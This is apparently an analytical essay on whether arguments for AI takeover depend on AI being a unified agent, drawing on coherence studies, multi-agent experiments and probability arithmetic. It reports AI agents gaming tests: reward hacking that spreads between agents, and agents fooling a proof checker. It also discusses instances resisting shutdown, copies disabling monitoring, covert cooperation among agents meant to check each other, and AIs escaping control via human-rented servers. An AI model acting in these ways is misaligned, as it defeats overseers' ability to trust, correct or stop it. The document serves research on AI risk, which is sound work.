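Models that researchers had retrained on narrow, harmful material did much worse. One trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions. Another, trained on facts that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" to "Who am I?" as to "Who are you?" Researchers use such models to study what a misaligned AI would be like, but Graham and colleagues warn that they may be too incoherent to teach us much about a coherent misaligned AI.

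The test was designed to catch only glaring contradictions, so the good results don't prove that the mainstream models are coherent. Developers also train their models to give particular answers to many of the questions. And a model that gives the same answer 20 times in a row can still depart from it partway through a week-long task.

According to Graham and colleagues, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) looked for coherent preferences in models by giving them thousands of choices between two options and trying to fit a utility scale to each model's answers. The scale allowed for some randomness, so a model could fit it by usually, but not always, choosing the option with the higher score. Larger models fit such scales better, which suggests that preferences become more coherent as models grow, the opposite of what the hot mess theory predicts.

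Several later studies, which Graham and colleagues also summarise, cast doubt on this. Mazeika and colleagues had asked models to choose between saving people from different countries, which forces a model to pick one even if it has no preference. When Khan and colleagues (2025) added a neutral option to comparisons of this kind, GPT-4o took it every time. Ajayi and colleagues (2026) changed the options in a controlled way. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B, but models at every level of ability often didn't. Two other teams found in 2026 that the values a model expresses depend heavily on the task it is doing, and that its stated preferences don't predict how it behaves on real tasks.

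In the newer evidence, current mainstream models rarely contradict themselves on clear questions, so "hot mess" is a poor description of them. But nobody has shown that one stable scale of preferences governs what they do across tasks, and a lone AI would need that to pursue its own plan for years.

### A hundred steps in a row

Small errors matter more in a long plan. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and any failure ruins the plan, a plan of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, the probability rises to about 90 per cent for 100 steps, but is only about 37 per cent for 1,000 steps.

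Taking over the world would surely require more than 100 steps, so an AI could be too erratic to do it. Such an AI would also be too erratic for many of the jobs that people most want to give it. Moving a bank's records to a new system or running a factory for a year also involves a long chain of actions in which a mistake can be expensive. Customers will pay a great deal for an AI that can do such work, so developers have a strong incentive to make each step more reliable.

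The calculation treats every mistake as permanent, so it understates the chance that an agent able to repair mistakes will finish a long plan. If an agent fails on one step in 100 but notices and repairs nine out of ten failures, it suffers a lasting failure once in 1,000 steps, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 per cent. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging many answers to the same question, a related kind of correction, reduces variance as theory predicts. They add that this is often impractical in the real world, where an agent can't undo its actions.

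A plan to take over would have problems that a bank's computer project doesn't. People would try to stop it, and the AI could hardly practise on the real thing. A failed attempt could also alert people. If failures went unnoticed, an agent with a 37 per cent chance of success on each attempt would have about a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. But it would get only one attempt if people switched it off after the first failure.

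An AI can also be reliable within each job without keeping the same goal from one job to the next. A locksmith may open a hundred difficult locks in a row without having any plans for what is behind them. Commercial pressure mostly favours reliability within the job, and customers would probably object to an AI that carried a purpose of its own from job to job.

### Why evolved minds have many goals

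*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* gives a reason from animal evolution to expect that even very capable agents will not have a single overriding goal. Natural selection weeds out poison-eating by killing the animals that do it, so animals evolved internal substitutes for selection. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the berry can kill it. Evolution added many more such mechanisms, including pain, fear, curiosity, attachment and, in humans, ideas about fairness. Each responds to different circumstances, and nothing in the body adds them up into one score.

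The resulting values often conflict. A hungry person overeats and remembers the diet later. An animal approaching food hears a twig crack, and its fear overrides its hunger. The paper treats this as an advantage, because an agent that can change course will cope better with unpredictable events. Competing values also moderate one another, because a solution that is extreme by one standard usually violates another. Language models have absorbed a similar mixture of values by learning from the writing of many people.

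A second part of the argument is that an agent would never finish thinking if it tried to judge every action by its effect on one final goal. A chess player with about 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns faces roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible games, more than the number of particles in the universe, and the real world offers far more possibilities than chess. An agent therefore needs values that determine what it can ignore. An AI that set out to remove every possible obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider termites, sunspots, burrowing rodents and so on without end.

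The first part is a persuasive account of how humans became so inconsistent, and it makes a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips less plausible. The second part proves less than it seems to. Chess programs have only one aim and can't examine 10⁸⁸ games either, but they beat every human player by searching a small part of the possibilities and estimating the rest. Similarly, a builder can build a house without a complete list of everything that could go wrong with it.

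Humans, the paper's main example of flexible, inconsistent agents, have still taken most of the world's good land from other animals. Having many goals protects a weaker party if at least one of those goals favours it, and humans' conflicting values restrained them only in such cases, as with mountain gorillas.

### The anthill

One participant in the dispute over the hot mess experiments agreed that the first superintelligence might well be incoherent, but expected a disaster anyway. The participant compared humanity to an ant colony living next to somebody much more capable. If that neighbour has opinions about how things should be, the ants' opinions won't count for long, even if the neighbour has no grand project.

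A homeowner might be unable to decide what to do with a garden that has an anthill in it. In spring he digs up the lawn for a patio, in summer he starts a pond instead, and in autumn he fills in the pond to plant vegetables. He wastes money and finishes nothing, but he still destroys the anthill, because he changes his mind only about how to use the ground, not about whether to leave it to the ants.

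Sohl-Dickstein suggested in 2023 that an agent's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently. If so, an agent with, for example, 100 units of ability that applies a fifth of them coherently would have an effective ability of 20, while one with 10 units that applies them all coherently would have only 10. More intelligent agents could therefore become less coherent and more powerful at the same time, as long as ability grows faster than coherence shrinks.

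AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about AI that resembles people. The essay argues that language models don't appear to be maximisers of any kind, because they learned mainly by imitating human writing. But competition for scarce resources leads even rational people into everything from petty crime to world war, and human-like AI could compete with humanity in the same way. The essay also notes that newer models go through a second phase of training that rewards correct answers however the models reach them, which could make them less human-like than models that only imitate.

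The anthill argument works only if the gap in ability is very large and the inconsistent party wants the ground in the first place. It also explains harm to the weaker party better than it explains a permanent loss of control. If the homeowner abandons the garden, ants will be back within a year. Similarly, a party that keeps changing its mind gives the weaker side chances to recover, unless the damage is permanent.

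### What inconsistency does to the analogies

The second-species argument can hold even if an AI is quite inconsistent, because the anthill argument is a version of it with a wider gap in capability. Errors in execution matter least here, since a logger who ruins one tree in ten still clears the forest.

Very short-lived goals would still be a problem for the argument, because people could rebuild once the AI systems stopped pursuing them, just as plants could grow back if a farmer soon stopped clearing a field.

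The comparison with the conquistadors is much weaker if an AI pursues its goals inconsistently. Cortés had only a modest advantage, so he had little room for wasted effort. If he had lost interest after the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, the city would probably have stood for at least a few more years. An AI only slightly more capable than its human opponents would need the same persistence.

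Even in a close contest, the AI wouldn't have to be highly coherent, because its chances would depend on how coherent it was compared with its human opponents. Humans are often inconsistent too. Governments change their policies after elections, allies fall out, and officials put off decisions about dangers that seem remote. An erratic AI might defeat an equally erratic humanity, but not one that had noticed the danger and organised itself to meet it.

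### What inconsistency does to the pursuit of power

For instrumental convergence, the kind of inconsistency matters more than the amount. An agent that has a clear goal but often makes mistakes has the usual reasons to seek resources, and perhaps an extra one, because its mistakes waste some of them. Random errors like those Hägele and colleagues measured would make such an agent worse at gaining power without making power any less useful to it.

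By contrast, an agent whose preferences conflict at random has no general reason to prefer the branch with more options, as the example of the fork showed. If the doubts about Mazeika and colleagues' findings are right, and models' preferences become inconsistent when the options change slightly, then theorems about agents with fixed utilities are a poor guide to what those models will seek.

Goals that change over time are an intermediate case. People save for old age without knowing what they will want by then, because they care about their future well-being. An AI that didn't care about its later goals would lack this reason to save resources for them, but it could still accumulate power. For example, if it acquires a password for one job and nobody revokes the password, it will still have it for the next job, whatever that job's goal is.

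An organisation can work in the same way. The US Congress was one of the least coherent institutions in Sohl-Dickstein's survey, but one reader of the survey thought it would still pursue money, security and influence if it had the power to do almost anything. Its majorities disagree about how to spend taxes, but all of them need tax revenue. An AI with competing goals could seek power for the same reason if most of those goals required it and none reliably counted against taking it from people.

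## Many copies and many separate systems

AI systems are difficult even to count, whereas Congress has a list of its members. A company can run one model as thousands of copies, called instances, each with its own context and task, and it can start or stop them at any moment. The instances may all work on one project, or they may serve thousands of customers whose interests conflict, while other companies run other models. To judge whether such a population could take over, we need to know which of its parts have goals, whether those goals agree, and whether the parts can act together.

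### What counts as one AI

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone in 2030 who lets an AI agent speed up a slow home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that uses another company's model, and sends out a cluster of small, cheap models to test the router and nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then the small models no longer exist, and nobody can identify the agent that approved the connection. Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors the story contains. The original agent and its seventeen copies could be one agent or eighteen, and the small models could be agents themselves or appendages of the larger ones.

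Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity, which connects each action to a responsible human, from thick identity, which picks out lasting units with stable, coherent goals. A court may need either one. Arguments about takeover depend on thick identity because they are about what AIs will pursue.

Philosophers have proposed several ways to count AIs. For example, suppose 50 machines, each running one model, hold 1,000 conversations between them. All the conversations start on a quick model, but the company moves 20 of them partway through to a slower model that reasons for longer. In 100 of the others, users ask the AI to play a villain, and in the remaining 880 it is the usual helpful assistant.

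| What counts as one AI | Number of AIs |
|---|---|
| Model: the trained network, considered in the abstract | 2 |
| Physical instance: a machine running a model | 50 |
| Virtual instance: one model's part in one conversation | 1,020 |
| Thread: a whole conversation, whichever models contribute | 1,000 |
| Persona: a character that recurs across conversations | 2 |

*What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (Chalmers, 2025) favours the thread, and *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out his reasons. A model in the abstract doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires describes it. Counting each machine as one system doesn't work well either, because a server in New York may process one message and a server in Texas the next, and a single chip handles many conversations at once.

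Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the thread. Within a conversation, a model reuses much of its earlier internal processing as well as the words on the screen. When Meta's Llama 3 70B produces the 101st word or word fragment, 64,000 channels bring it information from the previous 100. Beckmann and Butlin therefore think a conversation that switches models may involve two minds. They also take personas seriously, because narrow training can give a model a broad and consistent character. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may behave maliciously in conversations unrelated to programming.

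These philosophers mostly want to know where a mind would be, or whose welfare might matter. The choice matters for takeover because it affects how many instances could share a goal. If goals belong to threads, the company in the example has 1,000 agents, and each agent's goals disappear when its conversation ends. If goals belong to a persona, 900 assistants could share a goal without exchanging a message.

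Beckmann and Butlin accept that the right answer may depend on the purpose. They describe one approach, from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, that works fairly well for the purpose here. The approach is to identify the units whose behaviour people can predict by attributing a simple, coherent set of beliefs and desires to them. This is close to List's test for whether a group is an agent.

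### Copies with the same goals

Suppose a thousand instances of one model share the goal of calculating as many digits of pi as possible, no matter which instance does the calculating. Instrumental convergence then applies to each instance, and also to the whole population if it can act as one. When one instance gains a data centre, this serves the goal of all the others, so each has a reason to gain power but hardly any reason to keep it from the rest.

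Both takeover analogies fit such a population well. It would be more united than humans were when they displaced other animals, and more united than the conquistadors, who kept fighting one another. It would still need to organise itself, because parties with the same goal can get in each other's way, as when two search parties looking for the same lost child both search the same wood.

Goals with the same wording can still conflict. If two sisters each say "I want the last slice of cake", only one can get what she wants. Similarly, if a company has to cut ten instances down to one and each instance's goal is "I survive", at most one can succeed, so all ten have a reason to compete. If each instance's goal is "the model survives", all ten get what they want whichever one the company keeps, so the other nine may let it switch them off. All ten would still have a common reason to stop the company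 from deleting the model.

The paper *The Artificial Self* argues that an AI can coherently regard itself as an instance, a model or a persona. One reader suggests in a comment on the paper that an AI whose idea of itself included later versions might be delighted to be switched off for an update. To predict whether an AI will resist being switched off, we therefore need to know what it thinks would be lost.

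Assigned goals can conflict in the same way. If a house buyer and a seller both use the same model to negotiate, each copy may have the instruction "get my client the best price". The copies have identical training and instructions, but any money one gains for its client is lost by the other's client.

### Failing alike

Copies can also behave alike without acting together, in which case their failures may cluster. Suppose each of 1,000 copies has a 1 per cent chance of misreading an instruction as permission to switch off its monitoring software. On average, ten copies will misread it, whether or not their errors are independent. If the errors are independent, the number will usually be close to ten, and there is almost no chance that all the copies will misread it. If all the copies read the instruction the same way, there is a 99 per cent chance that none will misread it and a 1 per cent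 chance that all of them will.

A shared fault of this kind wouldn't amount to a takeover, because the copies would have no plan for what to do next. It could help someone else carry out a plan, though, if the people in charge had been relying on some copies to watch the others. But a shared fault is also easier to study, since testing one copy in the right situation reveals what the rest would do.

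A contributor to *The Pando Problem*, an online discussion of AI individuality, describes a way instances could cooperate that falls between shared faults and deliberate coordination. If developers train instances to do parts of a larger job, the instances may learn to expect cooperation from similar models. They might then keep cooperating out of habit, without exchanging messages, even when people later use them to check each other. The contributor offers this only as speculation, but people could test it by giving such instances opposing jobs and no way to communicate.

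### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a smooth fluid, starting at rest and pushed by a smooth force, can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. This solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how roughly 10,000 instances of an unreleased model found the proof about 88 hours after the company launched its first agents. Agents working on the problem sent each other 2.7 million messages. If the group that found the proof sent them all, each of its agents sent an average of about 270, or three an hour.

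The agents pursued a single aim that people had chosen. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Staff divided them into groups whose members could communicate only with each other. They asked some groups to prove that the fluid's motion always stays smooth and others to disprove it. Then nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. Staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems and showed them the new result. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

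This is strong evidence that thousands of instances can work as one party on a long and difficult task, but weak evidence that they would unite around an aim nobody had given them. More computing power clearly helped the agents, as instrumental convergence would lead us to expect, but staff decided to move it to them and the agents did not seize it.

But the human contribution may not be essential. Staff divided up the work, decided which approach looked best and circulated useful ideas. An AI coordinator could plausibly learn to do all of this, and Codex already helped circulate ideas.

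### Cheating that spreads

A behavior can also spread through a population of agents without anyone directing it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about four-fifths of them instances of a single OpenAI model. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Each agent worked on its own copy of a programming problem in which one test expected the wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Under the instructions, agents could not write code just to pass the tests, and had to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

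When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, each agent could open a file showing the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat didn't reliably stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated.

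Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating would spread. Each agent could see six neighbours' code, without any marks for acceptance. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. On the first problem, when the honest agents kept silent, the share of cheating agents rose from 11 per cent in the next round to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest.

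These agents came to behave alike, but they had no common project. Each submitted its own solution, and no agent gained anything when another passed. A teammate's cheat gave them a method that worked and, if the check had accepted it, apparent permission to use it. Permission mattered even without an example to copy. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and no such message.

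Drivers who see others parking free at a broken meter may do the same, but they won't give up their spaces for one another. To find out whether AI agents share a goal, a researcher would have to put them in a situation where one could help the others only by failing at its own task. Vaid's experiments didn't include such a choice.

The cheating also did not reliably carry over to new work. When agents moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty file. But when a fresh instance took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. The habit seems to have persisted mostly within a conversation, which fits Chalmers's way of counting better than counting by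 model. A goal that lasted for years would need a more dependable way to pass from one instance to the next, such as a shared memory or further training.

### Systems with different goals

In a population of AI systems with different developers, owners and goals, instrumental convergence applies to each system and may bring them into conflict. It doesn't apply to the population as a whole, because the population has no goal of its own.

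The species comparison still fits, since humans displaced gorillas while competing with each other. The conquest comparison fits less well, because the systems would need teams that could carry out a plan and few members who preferred the other side's rule. The conquistadors had both, even though they quarrelled.

Competition might produce such teams. Arbel and colleagues propose that the law allow a new kind of company, the A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court. An AI manager would need the company's money and computing power to achieve its goals, whatever they were. It would therefore share control only with AIs it was sure had the same goals, because others might spend those resources on their own projects. Companies whose managers chose the wrong AIs would lose their resources and close, so most surviving companies would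 have senior AIs that agreed with one another.

Arbel and colleagues base this forecast on instrumental convergence. If they are right, the thesis doesn't need to assume a unified party, because the usefulness of resources would help to create one from many instances. However, nobody has tested the forecast, and human companies can survive for decades while their directors feud. Arbel and colleagues also predict many companies with different goals, rather than a single party that includes every AI.

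They consider this sorting desirable. A company with coherent goals would try not to break the law, because fines would reduce the resources it needs. That should work as long as courts are strong enough to collect the fines.

### General ability that no single system has

Most research on AI safety assumes that the first artificial general intelligence will be a single system that its developers can test before they release it. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider another possibility, which they call patchwork AGI, where a network of specialised agents can do everything a human can, even though no single agent could do all of this alone.

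In their example, a client wants a report on a company's finances. Agent A takes the job and asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and profit figures from the documents, and Agent D writes code to analyse the trends. A then combines the results into a report that only the four together can produce.

Like Drexler, Tomašev and colleagues expect specialists to be cheaper, so they think networks like this will grow. Part of their case is out of date, because they wrote when most models could manage only software tasks that take a person less than three hours, and single models have since become much more capable. But the same reasoning could apply to harder jobs that even the best model available can't do alone.

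Whether instrumental convergence applies depends on how the network is organized. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish networks that work like companies from those that work like financial markets. A company-like network can pursue goals as a group agent, so it may have reason to seek power even if each specialist in it cares only about its own small task. A market-like network has no goals that power would serve, and if its members have only brief, bounded tasks, they have hardly any reason to seek power either.

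This makes it hard to judge such a network by testing its members. For example, one agent might list the diesel generators in a town, while another negotiates prices, a third pays for them and a fourth arranges for lorries to take them away. None of the four has the goal of depriving the town of emergency power. The reason for buying every generator at once would appear only in the coordinator's instructions.

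Humans also displaced gorillas collectively, so the species comparison fits the network with or without a coordinator, as long as what the agents take doesn't end up serving human purposes. The conquest comparison fits only if some part of the network keeps its aims throughout a long struggle.

Humans could be members too. Tomašev and colleagues describe a network that sets its own objectives and hires people only for narrow expert jobs or physical work. This resembles the fall of Tenochtitlan, where local warriors did most of the fighting and the Spaniards ended up in charge.

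People might not notice that a patchwork had become generally intelligent, since there would be no single system to test and perhaps no clear moment when it happened. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can do but that no member can do alone. They also suggest looking for clusters of agents that stay in close contact over time, which might be a sign that a market was becoming more like a company.

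### A population of several hundred million

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs wouldn't have to be any cleverer than people to be dangerous, because there could be so many of them. He supposes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running it takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computers that trained it could then run it for

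10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each, which is about 6 per cent of the number of working-age people in the world. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

Amodei's newer estimate has fewer copies working faster. He thinks the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million instances at 50 times human speed would do as much thinking as 50 million people.

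Karnofsky compares such a population to a huge and growing number of highly skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. People could try to switch off the computers, but he expects the AIs to find somewhere safe to run. For example, they might persuade or pay human allies to rent servers for them. From there they could do research, make money and build weapons until they were stronger than everyone else.

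The argument assumes unified agency. Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and he leaves why they would do so for later. He thinks the mere ability of AIs to win should already worry people. That is reasonable as far as it goes, but large numbers alone don't make a unified group. There are roughly 800 million left-handed people, and nobody worries about what they could do together, because they have no shared goal.

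One critic of the post makes the related objection that the AIs would seem to need a central body to keep an accurate picture of the world and turn it into plans, so that they could bribe officials, secure servers and deploy robots at the right moments. The critic asks what abilities this would require and what warnings people would get as AIs developed them.

OpenAI's mathematics run partly answers the objection, since it shows that a few people and many messages can keep thousands of agents working on one problem. But proving a theorem doesn't involve opponents who change their plans, and those agents had no need to hide. OpenAI says it monitored and isolated them throughout.

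### Why AIs might coordinate cheaply

Tomašev and colleagues give three reasons why groups of AIs might coordinate more easily than groups of people. AIs can exchange large amounts of information very quickly. If they are instances of the same model, they may disagree less about what to do. And a single coordinator could in principle deal with every member directly.

The last of these could save a lot of time. If each manager in a human organisation can supervise ten people, it takes four layers of staff below the head to reach 10,000 workers. If each layer passes on an instruction correctly 95 per cent of the time, only about 81 per cent of the workers will get it right. If an AI coordinator could instruct all 10,000 directly with the same accuracy, 95 per cent would get it right.

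Fast communication helps much less when AI systems don't trust each other, because they can lie just as quickly. Even a real copy of the same model may be working for a different client. Systems with different goals would need some way to verify each other's goals or enforce a bargain, and they might find coordination nearly as hard as people do. Copies with a common goal would need less verification and enforcement, so they could coordinate most easily.

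Karnofsky considers the objection that if many companies and governments have AI, no side will be able to overpower the rest. He replies that this won't help if the AIs all have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate against humans, because the outcome would then depend on the total strength of the AIs compared with that of humans. His reply is correct under those conditions, but the objection is really a doubt about whether the AIs would be willing to coordinate.

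### Rivals as allies and informers

Even a few AI systems that sided with humans, as some people guard gorillas, could make a conspiracy difficult by warning people about it. If ten systems know about a plan and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping quiet, the chance that they all keep quiet is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. With fifty systems, it is about half of 1 per cent. But if the fifty are copies that all decide the same way, the chance is still 90 per cent.

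Models from different developers sometimes react differently. In Vaid's experiments, an accepted cheat made cheating more common in every OpenAI model, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied it and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This doesn't mean that one company's models can be relied on to guard against cheating, because Vaid cites another study from 2026 in which an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

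Instances of the same model can also behave differently from one another. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that were trying to prove mathematical statements. One discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproved conjecture became trivially true and the checker accepted it. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents came across the fake ones. Some agents reported the cheating to the rest of the group, but Vaid notes that they had no tools to stop it. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes another case, among OpenAI agents, in which there is so far no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the misbehaviour.

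Karnofsky doubts that warning signs would save humanity. He expects AIs to cause trouble in scattered incidents, but not enough for the world to stop using them. Most hostile AIs would behave well and wait, as people who hate their government often do until they see that a revolt could succeed. Civil wars usually have warning signs, but the fighting can still begin very suddenly.

How much a warning helps may depend on when it comes. In one of Vaid's experiments, an honest agent told its teammates that the test was faulty and that the rules forbade the cheat. When the warning came before the system had marked the cheat as accepted, 20 per cent of the agents went on to cheat, compared with 82 per cent when it came afterwards.

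## Whether both arguments fail together

Rivalry among AI systems might give humans allies and informers, but it wouldn't refute every argument for fearing takeover. The table below shows how well the species comparison, the conquest comparison and instrumental convergence apply to five kinds of AI.

| Kind of AI | Species comparison | Conquest comparison | Instrumental convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
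| One unified agent | Holds if its goals conflict with human ones | Holds if its goals conflict with human ones | Applies, but how far the agent goes depends on all its goals |
| Pure tool | Fails | Fails | Doesn't apply until somebody gives the tool a task to pursue |
| Inconsistent agent | Holds if the gap in ability is large and the goals last long enough to do permanent harm | Much weaker | Applies if the agent merely makes mistakes, but not if its preferences conflict at random |
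| Many copies with the same goal | Holds | Holds if the copies can organise themselves | Applies to each copy, and to the whole population if it can act together |
| Many systems with different goals | Holds | Holds only if some systems form lasting teams and few prefer human rule | Applies to each system separately and may set them against one another |

The conquest comparison, the species comparison and the instrumental convergence argument fail together only if AI systems are purely tools, with no goals of their own. If AI instead consists of many systems with different goals, that weakens the conquest comparison most and the species comparison hardly at all.

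The closest thing to a premise that both arguments share is therefore weaker than unified agency. It is the claim that AI systems will have fairly stable goals of their own, which outlast any one task a user sets. Showing that future AI systems will conflict with one another would refute unified agency but not this weaker claim.

The weaker claim, that AI will have stable goals of its own, must be at least as probable as the claim that AI will be a unified agent, because unified agency implies stable goals. Suppose someone gives unified agency a 20 per cent chance and stable goals a 50 per cent chance. If they learn that AI won't be a unified agent, the chance of stable goals falls to 0.3/0.8, or 37.5 per cent, which weakens the claim but comes nowhere near refuting it.

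### What a shared premise costs

Simple arithmetic can show how much weaker two arguments are together when they share a premise. Suppose the premise about stable goals has a probability of 0.5. If it is true, each argument has a 0.6 probability of being sound, meaning that its premises are true and its conclusion follows. If it is false, neither argument is sound. Assume also that, given whether the premise is true, the soundness of one argument doesn't change the probability that the other is sound. Nobody has estimated these numbers, and they are not probabilities of takeover, which could happen even if every argument for it were unsound.

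If the premise is true, the chance that both arguments fail is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The overall chance that at least one is sound is therefore

0.5 × (1 − 0.4²) = 0.42.

Each argument has a 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 probability of being sound. If the two were independent, the probability that at least one was sound would be 1 − 0.7² = 0.51.

The difference grows as people add arguments. With five arguments that all share the premise, the probability that at least one succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵), or about 0.495, compared with about 0.83 for five independent arguments. Adding more arguments that share the premise can never raise the probability above 0.5, because they all fail if the premise is false.

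If one argument turns out to be unsound and we don't know where it went wrong, the probability that the other is sound falls from 0.3 to about 0.17, because the fault might lie in the premise they share. If we know that the fault lies elsewhere, the other argument may be unaffected. For example, if smallpox explains the fall of the Aztecs, the conquest comparison is much weaker, but this doesn't weaken the argument for instrumental convergence.

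It is too harsh to assume that both arguments are certain to fail without the premise. Suppose instead that each still has a probability of 0.1 of being sound. The chance that at least one is sound is then

0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.515,

compared with about 0.58 if they were independent.

If the premise is false, the species comparison is probably more likely to hold than instrumental convergence. The premise could be false because AI is erratic rather than because it is a tool, and an erratic party can still displace a much weaker one, as the homeowner does with the anthill. The following results assume a probability of 0.3 that the comparison is sound without the premise and 0.05 that instrumental convergence is.

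| Chance that each argument is sound if the premise is false | At least one sound | At least one sound, if they were independent | At least one sound, once we learn the premise is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for both | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 0.1 for both | 0.515 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 for the analogy, 0.05 for the theory | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.34 |

The loss from sharing a premise follows a simple formula. If the premise has probability *p*, and losing it lowers the two arguments' chances of being sound by *d*₁ and *d*₂, then

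loss = *p*(1 − *p*) × *d*₁ × *d*₂.

In the harshest case, the loss is 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09, the difference between 0.51 and 0.42. The loss is zero if either argument does not need the premise. It is also small when people are nearly sure the premise is true. At *p* = 0.95, the loss is less than 0.02 even in the harshest case.

Stegenga and Menon make a similar point about scientific evidence. They doubt that different lines of evidence rest on entirely separate background theories, but they think a shared assumption is a problem only if it is controversial. Two experiments that rely on the wave theory of light can still support each other. Similarly, all three arguments about AI share the assumption that it will become very capable. Even Kapoor and colleagues, who doubt that this will lead to takeover, expect rapid progress, so sharing that assumption weakens the arguments less than sharing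 the assumption about goals does.

### When agreement is worth something

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if people can reach it by several independent routes. If each of *m* routes has a probability *p* of going wrong, the chance that they all go wrong is *p*ᵐ. For three routes with a 30 per cent chance each, this is 2.7 per cent. A long chain of reasoning, by contrast, becomes less reliable with each added step, because each step is another chance to make a mistake.

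Wimsatt warns that robustness can be an illusion. In his main example, most leading biological theorists in the 1970s thought that natural selection between groups of organisms hardly mattered compared with selection between individuals. Nearly all of twelve mathematical models supported this view. But when the biologist Michael Wade bred flour beetles in the laboratory, he found that selection between groups could overwhelm selection between individuals, even when the two worked in opposite directions.

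Wade reexamined the models of group selection and found five unrealistic assumptions that many of them shared, each of which made group selection look weaker than it was. Every model made at least three of these assumptions, and five models made all of them. One was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they produce new groups, although differences in reproduction usually matter more.

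Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, not trying to discredit it. Wimsatt blames a habit of treating a group as a mere collection of individuals, which made their assumptions look natural. Writers on AI may have the reverse habit of treating a collection of systems as an individual, and Drexler makes a similar criticism about mind-like AI. The biologists found their mistake through an experiment that didn't depend on the models. Researchers can't safely stage an AI takeover, but they can test whether AI systems have stable goals.

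Varied evidence isn't always better, however. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, consider instruments that are either perfectly reliable or give random readings. Suppose a hypothesis has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and an instrument that tests it has a 20 per cent chance of being reliable. If the instrument is unreliable, it gives a positive reading 10 per cent of the time. One positive reading raises the probability of the hypothesis to 78 per cent. A second positive reading would raise it to 92 per cent if it came from a different instrument of the same kind, but to 96 per cent if it came from the same instrument. An unreliable instrument would rarely give two positive readings in a row, so the second reading is evidence that the instrument is reliable.

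In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier assume that a faulty instrument always errs in the same direction, because they think it strange to assume that the direction is random each time. A second reading from the same instrument then leaves the probability of the hypothesis at 78 per cent, while a positive reading from a separate instrument still raises it to 92 per cent. They prove that, in their model, two instruments with entirely independent faults always provide more support than two readings with a shared fault. But they find exceptions to other versions of the thesis and call it an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

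Claveau and Grenier's model fits arguments about AI better than the case Bovens and Hartmann describe. If people habitually picture AI as a person, that error will push every argument in the same direction. Bovens and Hartmann's case also depends on readings that could easily have come out negative. Someone writing another argument for AI takeover already knows its conclusion, so its agreement with the previous one is unsurprising.

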